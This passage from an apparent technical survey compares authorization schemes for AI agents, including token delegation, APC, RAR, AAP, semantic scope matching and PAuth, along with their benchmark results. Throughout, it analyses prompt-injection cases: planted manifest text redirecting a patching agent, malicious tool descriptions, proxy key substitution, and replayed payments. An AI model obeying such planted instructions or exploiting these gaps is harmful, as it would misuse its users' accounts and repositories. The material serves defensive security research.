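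In the patching system, the planner itself only needs to read manifests, but strict narrowing also means it must hold write access to pass it on. Giving it `repo:write` would let a hijacked planner edit files. The supervisor could prevent this by adding the caveat `agent = vulnerability-patcher-v1` to the token before giving it to the planner. The planner could still choose the repository and time limit, but only the patcher could use the token. This works if the service can verify the patcher's identity, for example through a key.

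A token that agents narrow offline cannot enforce a shared budget. The *AIP* token can carry a spending ceiling that agents can lower at each delegation, but *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that the ceiling applies to each token separately and is not a running balance. An agent with a 100-dollar ceiling could give three sub-agents a 100-dollar token each. Every token is within the parent's limit, but together they allow 300 dollars of spending. Preventing this requires a system outside the token that tracks total spending.

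### Authenticated delegation and *Bounded Agents*

South and colleagues (2025) proposed a framework for authenticated delegation, which extends OAuth to let a service verify that a particular user authorized a particular agent. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) starts from such an authorization and adds limits on how agents pass it on and combine its permissions.

Muruaga's design, the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), does not let agents write or narrow their own permissions. A gateway between the agents and their tools holds a signed record for the session and computes each agent's scope. A scope has four parts: permitted resources *R*, permitted types of action *A*, permitted classes of data *D* and forbidden combinations of actions *X*. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the delegator's scope with the scope for the recipient's role:

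*S₁* ⊓ *S₂* = (*R₁* ∩ *R₂*, *A₁* ∩ *A₂*, *D₁* ∩ *D₂*, *X₁* ∪ *X₂*)

Suppose the planner may read and write in two repositories, and the patcher's role allows reading, writing and deleting in one of them. The patcher can then read and write in that one repository, but it cannot delete anything because the planner had no delete permission to pass on. Forbidden combinations accumulate along the chain, so the patcher inherits all of the planner's.

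The gateway also keeps running totals against limits on delegation depth, irreversible actions, cost and potential damage. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows from one hop to the next. The proof requires each agent to inherit the budget its parent has already used. The gateway can track that usage, but a token narrowed offline cannot. The set may stay the same size, so the theorem gives little protection if the operator configures every role broadly.

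The forbidden combinations address leaks like the one Invariant demonstrated on GitHub, where the agent had permission for each call but the sequence caused harm. APC records the types of action taken during the session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination. This could have stopped the GitHub leak if the gateway had treated reading a private repository and writing to a public one as separate types of action.

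Muruaga tested these checks on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, the two prompt-injection benchmarks. In the AgentDojo test, he did not wait for the model to fall for an attack. He inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call, in 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack. The figures are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Attack | Without APC | With APC |
|---|---|---|
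| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo: sending data out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The zero success rates depend on a complete list of forbidden pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent list, 39.9 percent of the data-stealing attacks succeeded. Of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that succeeded, four used a pair missing from the list. In the other 14, the attacker's call had the same action type as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event.

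The checks also blocked some legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of task and attack, the share of user tasks the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points with simulated human approval. The checks took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99 percent of cases on an idle laptop processor, excluding time spent on the model and the network.

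Most of these results concern forbidden combinations and a declared task, so they are weak evidence about delegation between agents. To test delegation, Muruaga built 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight hops. APC gave the expected result in all of them, allowing 23 and refusing 76. Because he wrote both the system and the scenarios, the result shows that the code follows the design, but not how well it would resist an outside attacker. He also acknowledges that an attacker can evade the forbidden combinations by reading a file in one session and sending it in another.

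### Valid authority and the user's wishes

Muruaga excludes from APC's aims the question of whether a single authorized action "is the right one". The 60.4 percent of direct-harm attacks that succeeded mostly involve this problem. Each was a single call within the agent's scope, and stopping it would have required checking the call's arguments.

Surapani and colleagues explain that a better chain would not supply that check, because it would record who passed authority to whom and not where the content behind a call came from. An `act` claim, a macaroon and an *AgentCap* signature all record the passing of authority. Tracing planted text in a manifest requires a record of where the content came from, because the manifest's author never receives or passes on any authority.

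With the planner's five-minute token, the patcher could still read such a manifest at 08:03 and install a malicious package. Even if GitHub could verify every delegation from the owner to the patcher, the chain would not specify which package the owner wanted.

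## Writing the task and its limits into the token

Some designs add a description of the task to the token, because a delegation chain doesn't include one. They keep OAuth's ordinary flow but describe the access in structured fields such as a repository, a file or a maximum number of calls.

### Rich Authorization Requests

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, RFC 9396), an approved IETF standard, provides a general format for such descriptions. It defines a parameter called `authorization_details`, which a client can send wherever it could send a scope. The parameter contains a list of JSON objects, each with a required `type` that determines which other fields it may contain. The RFC offers five optional fields for common needs (`locations`, `actions`, `datatypes`, `identifier` and `privileges`), and API designers can add their own.

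Suppose the owner wants the patcher to open one pull request that changes `package.json`, the manifest of a JavaScript project. The client might send:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "pull_request",
    "locations": ["https://api.github.com"],
    "actions": ["open"],
    "identifier": "example/project",
    "paths": ["package.json"],
    "max_pull_requests": 1
  }
]
```

The type and the last two fields are made up for this example. GitHub would have to define them, because the RFC leaves the meaning of each type to the API. It would also have to specify which calls "open" covers, since a program normally creates a branch and commits the change to it before opening a pull request.

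The authorization server must reject unknown types and fields. It shows the request to the owner, who can grant all or part of it. The server can also add details that the owner chooses on the consent screen. In one of the RFC's examples, a client needs a medical record but doesn't know its number, so the user selects the record and the server adds the identifier. The owner could choose the repository the same way. The server then makes the approved object available to GitHub, usually as a claim in the JWT, and GitHub checks each call against it.

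Of the six failures described earlier for the patching system, this object stops some and limits the damage from others:

| Failure | Does the object stop it? |
|---|---|
| A thief replays the token | No, but the thief can only open this pull request |
| The classifier uses the patcher's credential | No, but the same limit applies |
| A false report leads the patcher to edit a critical system file | Yes, because the object permits only `package.json` |
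| The patcher skips the approval gate | Partly: it cannot merge the change, but the object doesn't refer to an approved plan |
| Planted text changes the file or the package version | It stops a different file but not a different version |
| The model misreads a version or deletes a package the program needs | No, because both are changes to `package.json` |

The client could add the package and version to the object. GitHub would then have to read the proposed change and compare it with those values, which is much more work than checking a scope.

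Developers also have to check how the fields in an object combine. In another of the RFC's examples, a client lists the actions `read` and `write` and the data types `contacts` and `photos` in one object. This gives it every combination, including permission to change the contacts. A client that needs only to read contacts and write photos must send two objects.

As with scopes, the API determines which of two `authorization_details` objects grants less access, and "OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests" provides no general way to compare them. An authorization server that narrows a token for a sub-agent therefore needs separate comparison rules for each object type.

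### The Agent Authorization Profile

Cruz (2026), in *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*, proposes a common set of claims for agents, so that each service doesn't have to invent its own. It is an individual Internet-Draft, and version -01 expired on 11 August 2026. An AAP token for the patcher might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://as.example.com",
  "sub": "vulnerability-patcher-v1",
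  "aud": "https://api.github.com",
  "iat": 1791360000,
  "exp": 1791360300,
  "jti": "token-0417",
  "agent": {
    "id": "vulnerability-patcher-v1",
    "type": "llm-autonomous",
    "operator": "org:example"
  },
  "task": {
    "id": "task-88",
    "purpose": "patch_vulnerable_packages",
    "created_by": "user:u17"
  },
  "capabilities": [
    {
      "action": "repo.open_pull_request",
      "constraints": { "max_requests_per_hour": 5 }
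    },
    { "action": "repo.merge_pull_request" }
  ],
  "oversight": {
    "requires_human_approval_for": ["repo.merge_pull_request"]
  },
  "delegation": {
    "depth": 0,
    "max_depth": 0,
    "chain": ["vulnerability-patcher-v1"]
  }
}
```

`agent` identifies the agent and the organization that runs it. It can also include the model's name and whether the agent's runtime environment is attested. GitHub must check that it recognizes the agent's identifier.

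The `task` claim contains an identifier and a purpose. The optional `created_by` field is the natural place to identify the user, because AAP agents normally obtain tokens through the client-credentials grant, so `sub` identifies the agent.

`capabilities` lists the permitted actions and their limits. An action without constraints works like an ordinary scope. Cruz defines standard constraints for request rates, internet domains, times, data sizes and similar limits, but none for a repository, file, payee or amount. A service would have to add its own constraint to limit the patcher to `package.json`.

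The draft is also ambiguous about how to match a call to a capability. It allows a call if any entry for the action permits it, but also has the server use the first match. Suppose a token lists `search.web` twice, first for example.org and then for trusted.example. A server that tries every entry would allow a search on trusted.example, while one that stops at the first `search.web` entry would refuse it.

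`oversight` lists actions that need a person's approval. GitHub must refuse to merge the pull request automatically and can return a link to an approval page. AAP doesn't define the approval process or a claim that records the result. The draft's sample code always refuses a listed action. The draft's full example token also lists `cms.publish` for approval but has no capability for it, so a server that follows the draft's order of checks would refuse the action before checking whether it needs approval.

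`delegation` records how far the work has passed from the original agent. In Cruz's example, a research agent hands web scraping to a tool. The authorization server removes permission to draft articles and cuts the hourly limit from 100 requests to 50, the permitted domains from two to one, and the token's lifetime from 60 minutes to 30. The server must never add a capability during delegation and must reduce the authority in some way. But a shorter lifetime alone satisfies that rule, so a sub-agent could receive all its parent's capabilities in a token that expires a minute earlier.

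In the same example, the new token's `sub` and `agent` claims still identify the research agent. The scraping tool appears in `chain`, and also in `aud` because it will receive the token. If a sub-agent obtained a token for GitHub this way, `aud` would name GitHub, and only `chain` would name the sub-agent. GitHub's mandatory check of the agent identifier could then succeed even if GitHub didn't recognize the sub-agent. Cruz recommends stricter treatment of chains that contain unknown actors but doesn't require it.

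AAP also has a `context` claim, which can limit a token to certain networks, times or regions, and an `audit` claim, which contains identifiers that connect log entries from different services.

### Checks that need stored state

GitHub can check some AAP rules by comparing the token with the call. Others require information that the token doesn't contain:

| Rule | What GitHub needs besides the token and the call |
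|---|---|
| Action, HTTP method, request size, delegation depth | Nothing |
| Signature | The authorization server's public key |
| Issuer and audience | A list of trusted issuers and its own identifier |
| Expiry and time window | An accurate clock |
| Recognized agent, confidentiality of the data | Its own lists and labels |
| Requests per minute, hour or day | A counter for the token, shared by all its servers |
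| Revocation | Up-to-date revocation information |
| Human approval | A record that the person approved this action |
| Consistency with the stated purpose | A judgment that AAP does not standardize |

The counters are weaker than they look because Cruz's draft counts calls separately for each token. The draft recommends that agents obtain a new token after 80 percent of the current one's lifetime, for example after 48 minutes of an hour. Each new token has a new identifier and therefore a new count, so even an honest agent exceeds its hourly limit if it works fast enough. The hourly quota also resets on the hour, so an agent with a limit of 50 can make 50 calls at 07:59 and another 50 at 08:00.

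Failed calls and retries count toward AAP's quotas, so if the owner allows only one pull request, a network timeout could use it up. The `max_pull_requests` field in the earlier object also needs a stored count, but GitHub could define it to count only pull requests that exist, and store the count with the owner's grant so that a new token under the same grant would not reset it.

Cruz's rules for checking the purpose are inconsistent. One requires the resource server to verify that each request is consistent with `task.purpose`, but a later passage makes any check of meaning optional and requires only that the purpose not be empty. The privacy advice makes checking the meaning harder, because it recommends a broad category such as `research` over a full description. Any change to `package.json` would be consistent with `patch_vulnerable_packages`, whatever version the patcher installed.

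### Matching a task to scopes

El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, give the authorization server the text of the user's request. In their design, a trusted proxy sits between the user, the agent and the authorization server:

1. The user sends a request in ordinary language to the proxy. The proxy stores the text and passes it to the agent with a request number.
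2. The agent decides which tools it needs and asks the proxy for the corresponding scopes, quoting the number.
3. The proxy looks up the original text and sends it to the authorization server along with the requested scopes.
4. The server uses a language model to judge whether the scopes suit the request. If they do, it issues a token through the usual OAuth exchange.

For example, a user asks an agent to list the search services in an Azure cloud subscription. The agent needs the scope `search-service-list` but also requests `subscription-list`. An ordinary authorization server would grant both if the agent's policy allowed them. The matching server should refuse `subscription-list` because the task doesn't need it.

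El Helou and colleagues tested two matchers. In the similarity matcher, a language model describes the ideal tool for the task. The server converts this description and those of all available tools into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. It approves the requested tool if that tool's description is the closest match to the ideal one and similar enough. In the reasoning matcher, a language model uses the task and the requested tool's name and description to judge whether the tool is appropriate.

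The researchers found no dataset that contained both suitable and unsuitable requests, so they built one called ASTRA. It covers 352 tools from 12 public MCP servers. They instructed GPT-4o to write realistic tasks that needed one, two or three tools from the same server but didn't ask for those tools directly. This produced 1,056 tasks for each number of tools. They then added unsuitable requests, 80 percent of them for other tools on the same server and the rest for tools on an unrelated server.

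GPT-4o also served as the language model in both matchers, with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large producing the embeddings. On the test data, which shared no tools or servers with the data used for tuning, the results were:

| Matcher | Tools needed | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Reasoning | 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Reasoning | 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
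| Reasoning | 3 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Precision is the share of approved tools that the task needed, and recall is the share of needed tools that the matcher approved. For tasks with three tools, El Helou and colleagues also report a false negative rate of 0.78, which seems to be the share of tasks in which the matcher refused at least one needed tool. If the matcher approves each needed tool independently 57 percent of the time, it approves all three in about 19 percent of tasks, so an agent would fail or have to ask again on most of them.

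The matcher did better on Toucan, a public dataset whose tasks often list the required actions one by one. On three-tool tasks there, it had an accuracy of 0.82 and a recall of 0.86. Users who spell out each step would probably have fewer problems than those who write "fix the vulnerable packages".

Wrongly approving a tool matters more for security than wrongly refusing one. If the test had roughly equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable requests, as the published figures imply, the reasoning matcher approved about 7 percent of unneeded tools for one-tool tasks and 13 percent for three-tool tasks. The researchers chose those tools at random, whereas an attacker would look for a harmful tool that sounded relevant. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes.

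*CAPMAS* (2026) reports better results with a small text encoder trained on the available APIs. On ASTRA and another dataset, it retrieved the right set of privileges about 91 percent of the time, in 17 milliseconds. That figure isn't directly comparable with the three-tool accuracy of 0.72, because the encoder had seen the APIs during training and El Helou and colleagues tested on unfamiliar ones. The system retrieves a fixed number of privileges, which limits how many a task can receive but can give a simple task more than it needs. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), CAPMAS puts the selected permissions into macaroons.

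There may also be no single correct answer for a matcher to find. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) gives a task in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, for which either of two permissions is enough. Neither includes the other, and Microsoft assigns both the same privilege level. A server looking for the smallest permission would need another criterion to choose between them.

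El Helou and colleagues treat each tool as a scope, so even a perfect matcher would select only kinds of action. It could let the patcher open a pull request without letting it delete a repository, but it would not limit the pull request to `package.json`.

### Values that emerge during a task

RFC 9396 partly addresses the objection from Sharma and colleagues that every call needs its own permission, because a single request can contain several objects. One of the RFC's examples combines access to account information with permission to make a payment. The owner could approve pull requests for five repositories on one screen if the client knew all five beforehand.

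Values that the agent hasn't computed yet, such as a safe package version, are harder to write into the token. The client can wait for the value and ask the owner again, or it can leave the value open from the start.

Leaving some details open is often good enough. The object for `package.json` fixes the repository and the file, and the owner can still reject the pull request before anyone merges it. Caps can work for payments too. In Sharma and colleagues' example, the user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account. If the user expects that quarter to be about 100 dollars, the permission could name the user's Citi account as the payee and limit the payment to 150 dollars. If the correct amount is 100 dollars, a hijacked agent could overpay by at most 50, and the money would still go to the user's account.

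This approach works less well if the agent also has to find the payee, as when a user asks it to pay whichever supplier offers the lowest price. A list of approved suppliers would stop the agent from paying a stranger, but planted text could still make it choose the most expensive supplier on the list.

Sharma and colleagues regard a spending cap as access control, a general boundary that applies whatever the task, and not as authorization for a particular task. By that definition, a token with a cap still gives the agent too much authority. Whether this justifies a more complicated system depends on how much harm the agent could do within the token's limits. For a reversible change or a small payment to a known account, the possible harm may be too small.

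### Who writes the description

The authorization server's signature proves that nobody has changed the task description since the server issued the token, but not that the description matches what the user asked for. If the agent wrote the description, the token records the agent's account of the user's request.

Suppose planted text in a manifest convinces the planner that the fix also requires a change to `deploy.sh`. The client adds that file to `paths`, the authorization server signs the object, and GitHub correctly allows the edit. With Rich Authorization Requests, the owner might notice the extra file on the consent screen, but in the client-credentials grant the server checks the request against the client's policy and no user sees it. Lodderstedt and colleagues require clients to protect the details from tampering in the browser if their integrity matters, for example by signing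 the request, but this doesn't help if the client's own description is false.

AAP doesn't establish where the task description comes from. In Cruz's example, an agent requests a token with the scope `aap:research`. The resulting token contains the purpose `research_climate_data` and a task identifier, neither of which appears in the request. In a sample policy, the operator sets the permitted actions and limits in advance, but for a class of agents rather than for one user's task. If the agent supplies the purpose, checking its actions against that purpose shows only whether they match the agent's own statement.

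Someone other than the model could write the task description. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares broad tokens with task-scoped ones in an experiment where a file reviewed in advance lists the permitted actions and resources for each task. The model cannot write or expand the list. This is a sound way to test whether a service enforces limits, but the paper states that it is not evidence of "dynamic intent understanding". Outside an experiment, a person or program would have to prepare such a list for every new task.

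The resource server could also provide the description. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for services to publish the fields that their authorization types require. In the January 2026 version of this IETF draft, a service that refuses a call can return the exact object the client should request. That object would describe the call accurately, but the agent would still have chosen the call. For example, if a hijacked patcher tried to edit `deploy.sh`, GitHub would describe the edit correctly even though the owner never wanted it.

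*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a main agent to write narrower limits for its sub-agents. In its case study, the main agent must decide whether satellite images, survey data and legal documents justify a reported boundary change. The trained agent gives its image, survey and legal sub-agents access only to the tools and files each one needs, and still completes the task. Such training can reduce careless grants, but it offers little protection if the main agent is hijacked, because that agent sets the limits.

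El Helou and colleagues' proxy is a better safeguard because the agent can't alter the text sent to the authorization server. But they also allow another agent to send the request, in which case the proxy stores text that a model wrote. If a hijacked planner tells the patcher to edit `deploy.sh`, the proxy will forward that instruction accurately, and the matcher will probably approve the edit because it fits the instruction. El Helou and colleagues leave preserving the original request across a chain of agents to future work. The matcher also relies on tool descriptions, so a malicious tool provider could write a description that fits many common tasks.

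*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) recommends converting the user's instructions into structured permissions that people can review and audit. If someone reviewed these permissions before the agent read any outside text, an attacker would have less opportunity to influence them. The reviewer would still have to notice an unnecessary file or an excessive limit, and could not check values that emerge later. Sharma and colleagues' PAuth design instead has each service derive the permitted calls from the user's own request.

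## Deriving the permitted calls from the user's request

PAuth (Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization) drops the scope and treats the user's request as the permission. Each service reads the request and works out which calls, with which arguments, a faithful agent would make. It accepts those calls without a consent screen and asks the user about any others. Sharma and colleagues compare the agent to an escrow company in a house purchase. After the buyer signs one contract, the company can pay the inspector or the seller as the contract requires, but it cannot take more money from the buyer's account a month later.

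### From a request to a slice

Suppose a user tells an agent: "If the balance of my Citi credit card is over 1,000 dollars, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." PAuth turns this into a rule at Chase in five steps:

1. The user signs the text, so the agent cannot alter it unnoticed.
2. A proxy next to the agent sends the signed text to the services, along with descriptions of the available tools.
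3. Chase's own language model translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program may contain tool calls, assignments, arithmetic, `if` statements without `else`, and a few functions on lists, but no loops. If the program breaks these rules, the server lets the model try again up to twice. After that, it authorizes no calls for the task.
4. Ordinary code, with no language model involved, reduces the program to a slice, a description of the exact call that Chase should expect.
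5. The server compiles the slice into rules that it can check quickly.

Chase's model might write this program:

```python
bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
if bal > 1000:
    Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
```

Chase never runs it. The server keeps only the parts that determine the transfer:

```
let bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
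```

Here `let` names a value and `assert` states a condition that must hold. If the user had also asked for an email about the payment, the program would include the email, but Chase's slice would not, because the transfer doesn't depend on it.

This reduction can also lose the order in which the user wants steps done. Suppose the owner of the patched repository writes "run the tests, then merge the change". If the merge uses no result from the tests, the slice for the merge omits them, and a hijacked agent could merge without testing. "If the tests pass, merge the change" would keep the tests as a condition. *FAVA* (2026) examines instruction files for coding agents in public GitHub repositories and reports that 90 percent of the repositories set constraints on order, such as not committing before running tests.

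### Envelopes and the payment to Citi

When Chase receives a request to transfer 300 dollars, it must check that 300 is a quarter of the balance. The agent could misreport the balance, so Citi returns it in a signed envelope that pairs the value, here 1,200, with the expression that produced it, `Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")`. The proxy attaches the envelope to the transfer request. Chase verifies Citi's signature, checks that 1,200 is greater than 1,000, and compares a quarter of 1,200 with the requested amount. It also compares the recipient with the one in the slice.

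| Balance in the envelope | Requested transfer | Chase's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 300 to Citi | Accepts |
| 1,200 | 301 to Citi | Asks the user |
| 1,200 | 300 to John | Asks the user |
| 1,000 | 250 to Citi | Asks the user, because the balance is not over 1,000 |
| 1,200, with an invalid signature | 300 to Citi | Drops the call |

The question to the user states the details, such as "Do you want to transfer 301 dollars to Citi?"

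Envelopes can also cover a calculation that passes through several services. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, service F returns 5. The agent adds 1 and sends 6 to service G, which returns 17. The agent then computes 2 × 17 + 100 and sends 134 to service H. G's envelope pairs 17 with the expression `G.g(F.f(1)+1)`, so H can confirm the calculation without calling F or G.

An envelope shows which service supplied a value, which is part of the record of content that Surapani and colleagues find missing from delegation chains. It does not show whether an outsider influenced the value. In one test task, the user asks the agent to refund 10 dollars that a friend has just sent. The bank's slice finds an incoming payment of that amount among the last ten transactions and returns the money to its sender. If a stranger had also sent 10 dollars, the bank might refund the stranger, even though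 its records and signatures were correct.

Exact comparison also causes practical problems. A quarter of a 1,201.37 dollar balance is 300.3425 dollars, which no bank can transfer. Sharma and colleagues list no rounding function for the restricted language, so a sensible payment of 300.34 dollars could trigger a question. The refund slice also fixes the payment's subject line as "Refund", a word the user never specified, so a payment with the subject "Dinner refund" would not match.

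The rules are less strict about repetition. In the PAuth procedure that Sharma and colleagues describe, the server compares each call with the rules but does not mark a rule as used, so a hijacked agent could apparently make the 300-dollar payment ten times with the same envelope. This seems to conflict with their statement that PAuth leaves no permission behind once the task is finished. They also acknowledge that an agent could replay an authorized call from another session, and leave each service to prevent this. A service could address both problems by limiting how often each rule applies.

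### The AuthBench results

Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthBench, to test PAuth. It uses four task suites from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, and a new shopping suite in which payments depend on prices and budgets at another service.

| Suite | Benign tasks | Adversarial calls |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 16 | 52 |
| Slack | 19 | 73 |
| Workspace | 40 | 205 |
| Travel | 20 | 200 |
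| Shopping | 5 | 104 |
| Total | 100 | 634 |

The researchers generated the adversarial calls by replaying a legitimate run of each task and then issuing calls that changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634. With the original wording of the 100 benign tasks, it accepted 71 and prompted the user about the other 29. After the researchers rewrote some of the tasks, it accepted all 100 without prompting the user. The five shopping tasks were fully specified from the start, so all 29 must come from AgentDojo, which means about 31 percent of the 95 AgentDojo tasks needed the user's help.

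Rewriting the tasks involved doing some of the agent's work. In one original task, the agent must invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", using details in a message from Bob. The new version gives her name, her email address and the two channels, which someone had to find by reading Bob's message.

"Stopped" means PAuth would have asked the user, so the protection depends on the user's answer. The study involved no users. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) cites evidence that people accept the vast majority of permission prompts. PAuth's prompts should be rarer and more specific than most, which may help, but a user who expects to pay about 300 dollars could easily approve 301.

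The perfect score on adversarial calls mainly confirms that the models translated these tasks correctly and that the checking code works. If a slice is right, an exact comparison will reject any wrong amount or recipient. Two authors inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors. They didn't report trying to make a server's model produce a faulty slice, which would have been a harder test.

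Sharma and colleagues report that their baseline, operator-level scopes, allowed every call with changed operands, but they give no count or table. Operator-level scopes ignore operands by definition, so they could not have rejected these calls. An ordinary scope could have stopped some of the calls to unrelated tools. A comparison with Rich Authorization Requests, which can fix an amount and a recipient, would have shown more clearly what PAuth adds.

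The researchers used GPT-4.1 for the main runs and tried GPT-5-Mini, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Sonnet-4.5 on parts of the benchmark. All four wrote correct code for every task they received. Translation cost an average of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model and suite. Each participating server pays this once per task, not once per call. The paper doesn't report latency, although the translation must finish before a server can authorize the agent's first call.

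Sharma and colleagues also ran the tests on OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent program, with each suite on a separate MCP server, and got the same results. This shows that PAuth can exchange envelopes over a network and work with an unmodified agent. But the second run used the same tasks and adversarial calls, and the services contained invented data, so it adds little evidence about attacks outside the benchmark.

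### Ambiguous requests

Requests in ordinary language can be ambiguous, which is a natural objection to using them as permissions. Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity and excessive permissions are separate problems, since an OAuth scope permits too much even when the request is clear. For unclear requests, they suggest that the agent restate the task and have the user confirm it, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary before booking.

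The reply supports the criticism of OAuth better than it supports PAuth. A vague request doesn't change the meaning of a scope, but it can change the limits that PAuth derives. Suppose a Citi card has a current balance of $1,600 and a statement balance of $1,200. "A quarter of my balance" could mean $400 or $300. If the agent and Chase's model interpret it differently, the user gets an unnecessary question. If both choose the current balance but the user meant the statement balance, Chase pays $400 without asking.

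Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors will almost always cause extra questions and very rarely let a bad call through, because to let one through, a wrong rule would have to match it by coincidence. This is plausible for random errors, but the agent and the bank may use similar models that misread a sentence in the same way. A hijacked agent could also search for a rule that permits too much by imitating the servers' translation, a method the paper suggests honest agents use to predict which calls will trigger a question.

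### Values that need a model's judgment

Some values cannot appear in a slice because a model has to find or write them while the task runs. In one of the paper's examples, the user wants the Citi balance sent to the third email address in `contacts.txt`. Gmail's server can't derive that address from the request, so its slice contains a placeholder that no real value can match, and Gmail will always ask the user before sending the message.

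The agent can avoid the question by reading the file first. It then inserts the address into the task, highlights it and asks the user to sign the new text. But by then, the agent has read outside material. If an attacker has changed the file, the highlighted address may be the attacker's, and once the user signs, Gmail treats it as the user's own choice. Sharma and colleagues accept this dependence and list the user's careful review of every task among PAuth's trust assumptions.

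Reviewing one text is easier than approving every call in a long task. However, Sharma and colleagues expect agents to plan further ahead and put more steps into each request to reduce the number of approvals. A wrong address would be easier to miss in these longer requests.

The patching system would run into this limit quickly. If osv.dev returned a safe package version in a signed envelope and GitHub offered a tool for setting that version, GitHub could check the change. But if the tool accepts a file's full new text and the patcher's model writes it, GitHub has nothing to compare the text with and must ask the owner. A request to replace every vulnerable package is even harder to handle because the restricted language has no loops, so the server's model must write out a fixed number of steps before anyone knows how many packages need replacing. PAuth is better suited to payments, bookings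 and other calls whose arguments services can look up or calculate.

### Models and keys at every service

PAuth requires a language model at every participating service. Sharma and colleagues consider this realistic and point to NLWeb, a Microsoft project that gives websites natural-language interfaces. A service that hasn't adopted PAuth can't sign envelopes, so Chase could not confirm a balance from a bank without it. For ordinary websites, Sharma and colleagues propose a trusted proxy that applies the rules, holds the user's OAuth tokens and forwards authorized calls as normal OAuth requests, which makes the protection dependent on that proxy.

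In PAuth, Chase's language model writes the limits for the agent's model but never reads the emails, web pages or tool results that could hijack the agent. Sharma and colleagues therefore conclude that prompt injection cannot reach Chase's model. But it does read tool descriptions from all the connected services, and these arrive through the proxy next to the agent, which PAuth does not trust. The user signs the task text, but the paper describes no signature on the tool descriptions. A malicious service could put instructions in one. The restricted language would let those instructions produce only a short program, but that program could still contain a transfer to the wrong account.

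The same untrusted proxy passes public keys between the services when they start. Sharma and colleagues say the proxy cannot forge envelopes because it lacks the services' private keys. But unless Chase can confirm independently that a key belongs to Citi, the proxy could supply its own key under Citi's name. It could then sign a false balance of $40,000, and Chase would accept a $10,000 payment. Chase could prevent this by getting the key directly from Citi.

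### What the services learn

Every service that derives a slice sees the full text of the task. Sharma and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because a service must read the task to check whether an agent is following it. They add that a service learns values from other services only when it needs them for its own check. In the Citi example, Chase would see the 300-dollar payment in any case, and they regard the user's decision to link the accounts as consent to sharing the rest.

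This understates what Chase learns. Citi's envelope contains the full balance, and even without it, Chase could calculate the balance by multiplying 300 by four. In the implementation, the proxy also sends the task to every connected service, whether or not the task involves it. If a user asks the agent to pay a divorce lawyer, a connected travel site would receive that request. Sending the text only to the services involved would be an easy improvement, but each would still see the whole request.

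In *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), an Internet-Draft submitted to the IETF, the agent sends the authorization server a structured proposal instead of the user's original wording. This reveals less to the server, but the agent writes the proposal and may misstate the request. The draft also defines an `evidence` claim to record where the user's instruction came from.

### Other designs that start from the request

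No independent team appears to have repeated the AuthBench tests. The experiment in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* used prewritten limits, so it didn't test the translation of ordinary language into limits. Several other designs from 2026 include that translation or depend on it.

In ToolFence, by Li and colleagues, a separate model reads only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions, then lists the permitted tools, the allowed sources for their arguments, and limits on use. A program without a language model then checks each call. If the user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, ToolFence can accept an account number from that bill and reject one from another message. PAuth would treat a value the agent has to find in a file as unpredictable and ask the user. ToolFence avoids that question, but if an attacker has altered the bill, the payment still goes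 to the wrong account.

When a task needs a step that the original list lacks, another isolated model decides whether to allow it. Li and colleagues chose this over asking the user because frequent prompts tire people. On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the share of successful attacks from 21.2 percent to zero, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell by 2 percentage points. In a timed subset of runs, tasks took 1.63 times as long as without protection, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL, an earlier defense.

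ToolFence checks calls inside the agent's system, in a controller that Li and colleagues assume no attacker can modify. Malware that takes over this system could bypass the controller and use the OAuth tokens directly. PAuth performs its check at the bank, so the check still applies when the agent is malicious.

Some of these designs also track repeated calls. ToolFence rejects a second copy of a transfer that the user requested once. *TraceGrant* (2026) connects each action to an unfinished part of the task, evidence for its important arguments and a remaining budget. In *Agenra* (2026), a call that passes the check uses up part of its quota even if the tool then fails. This prevents a hijacked agent from repeating a payment by claiming that the first one failed, but an honest agent may need new permission to retry after a network error.

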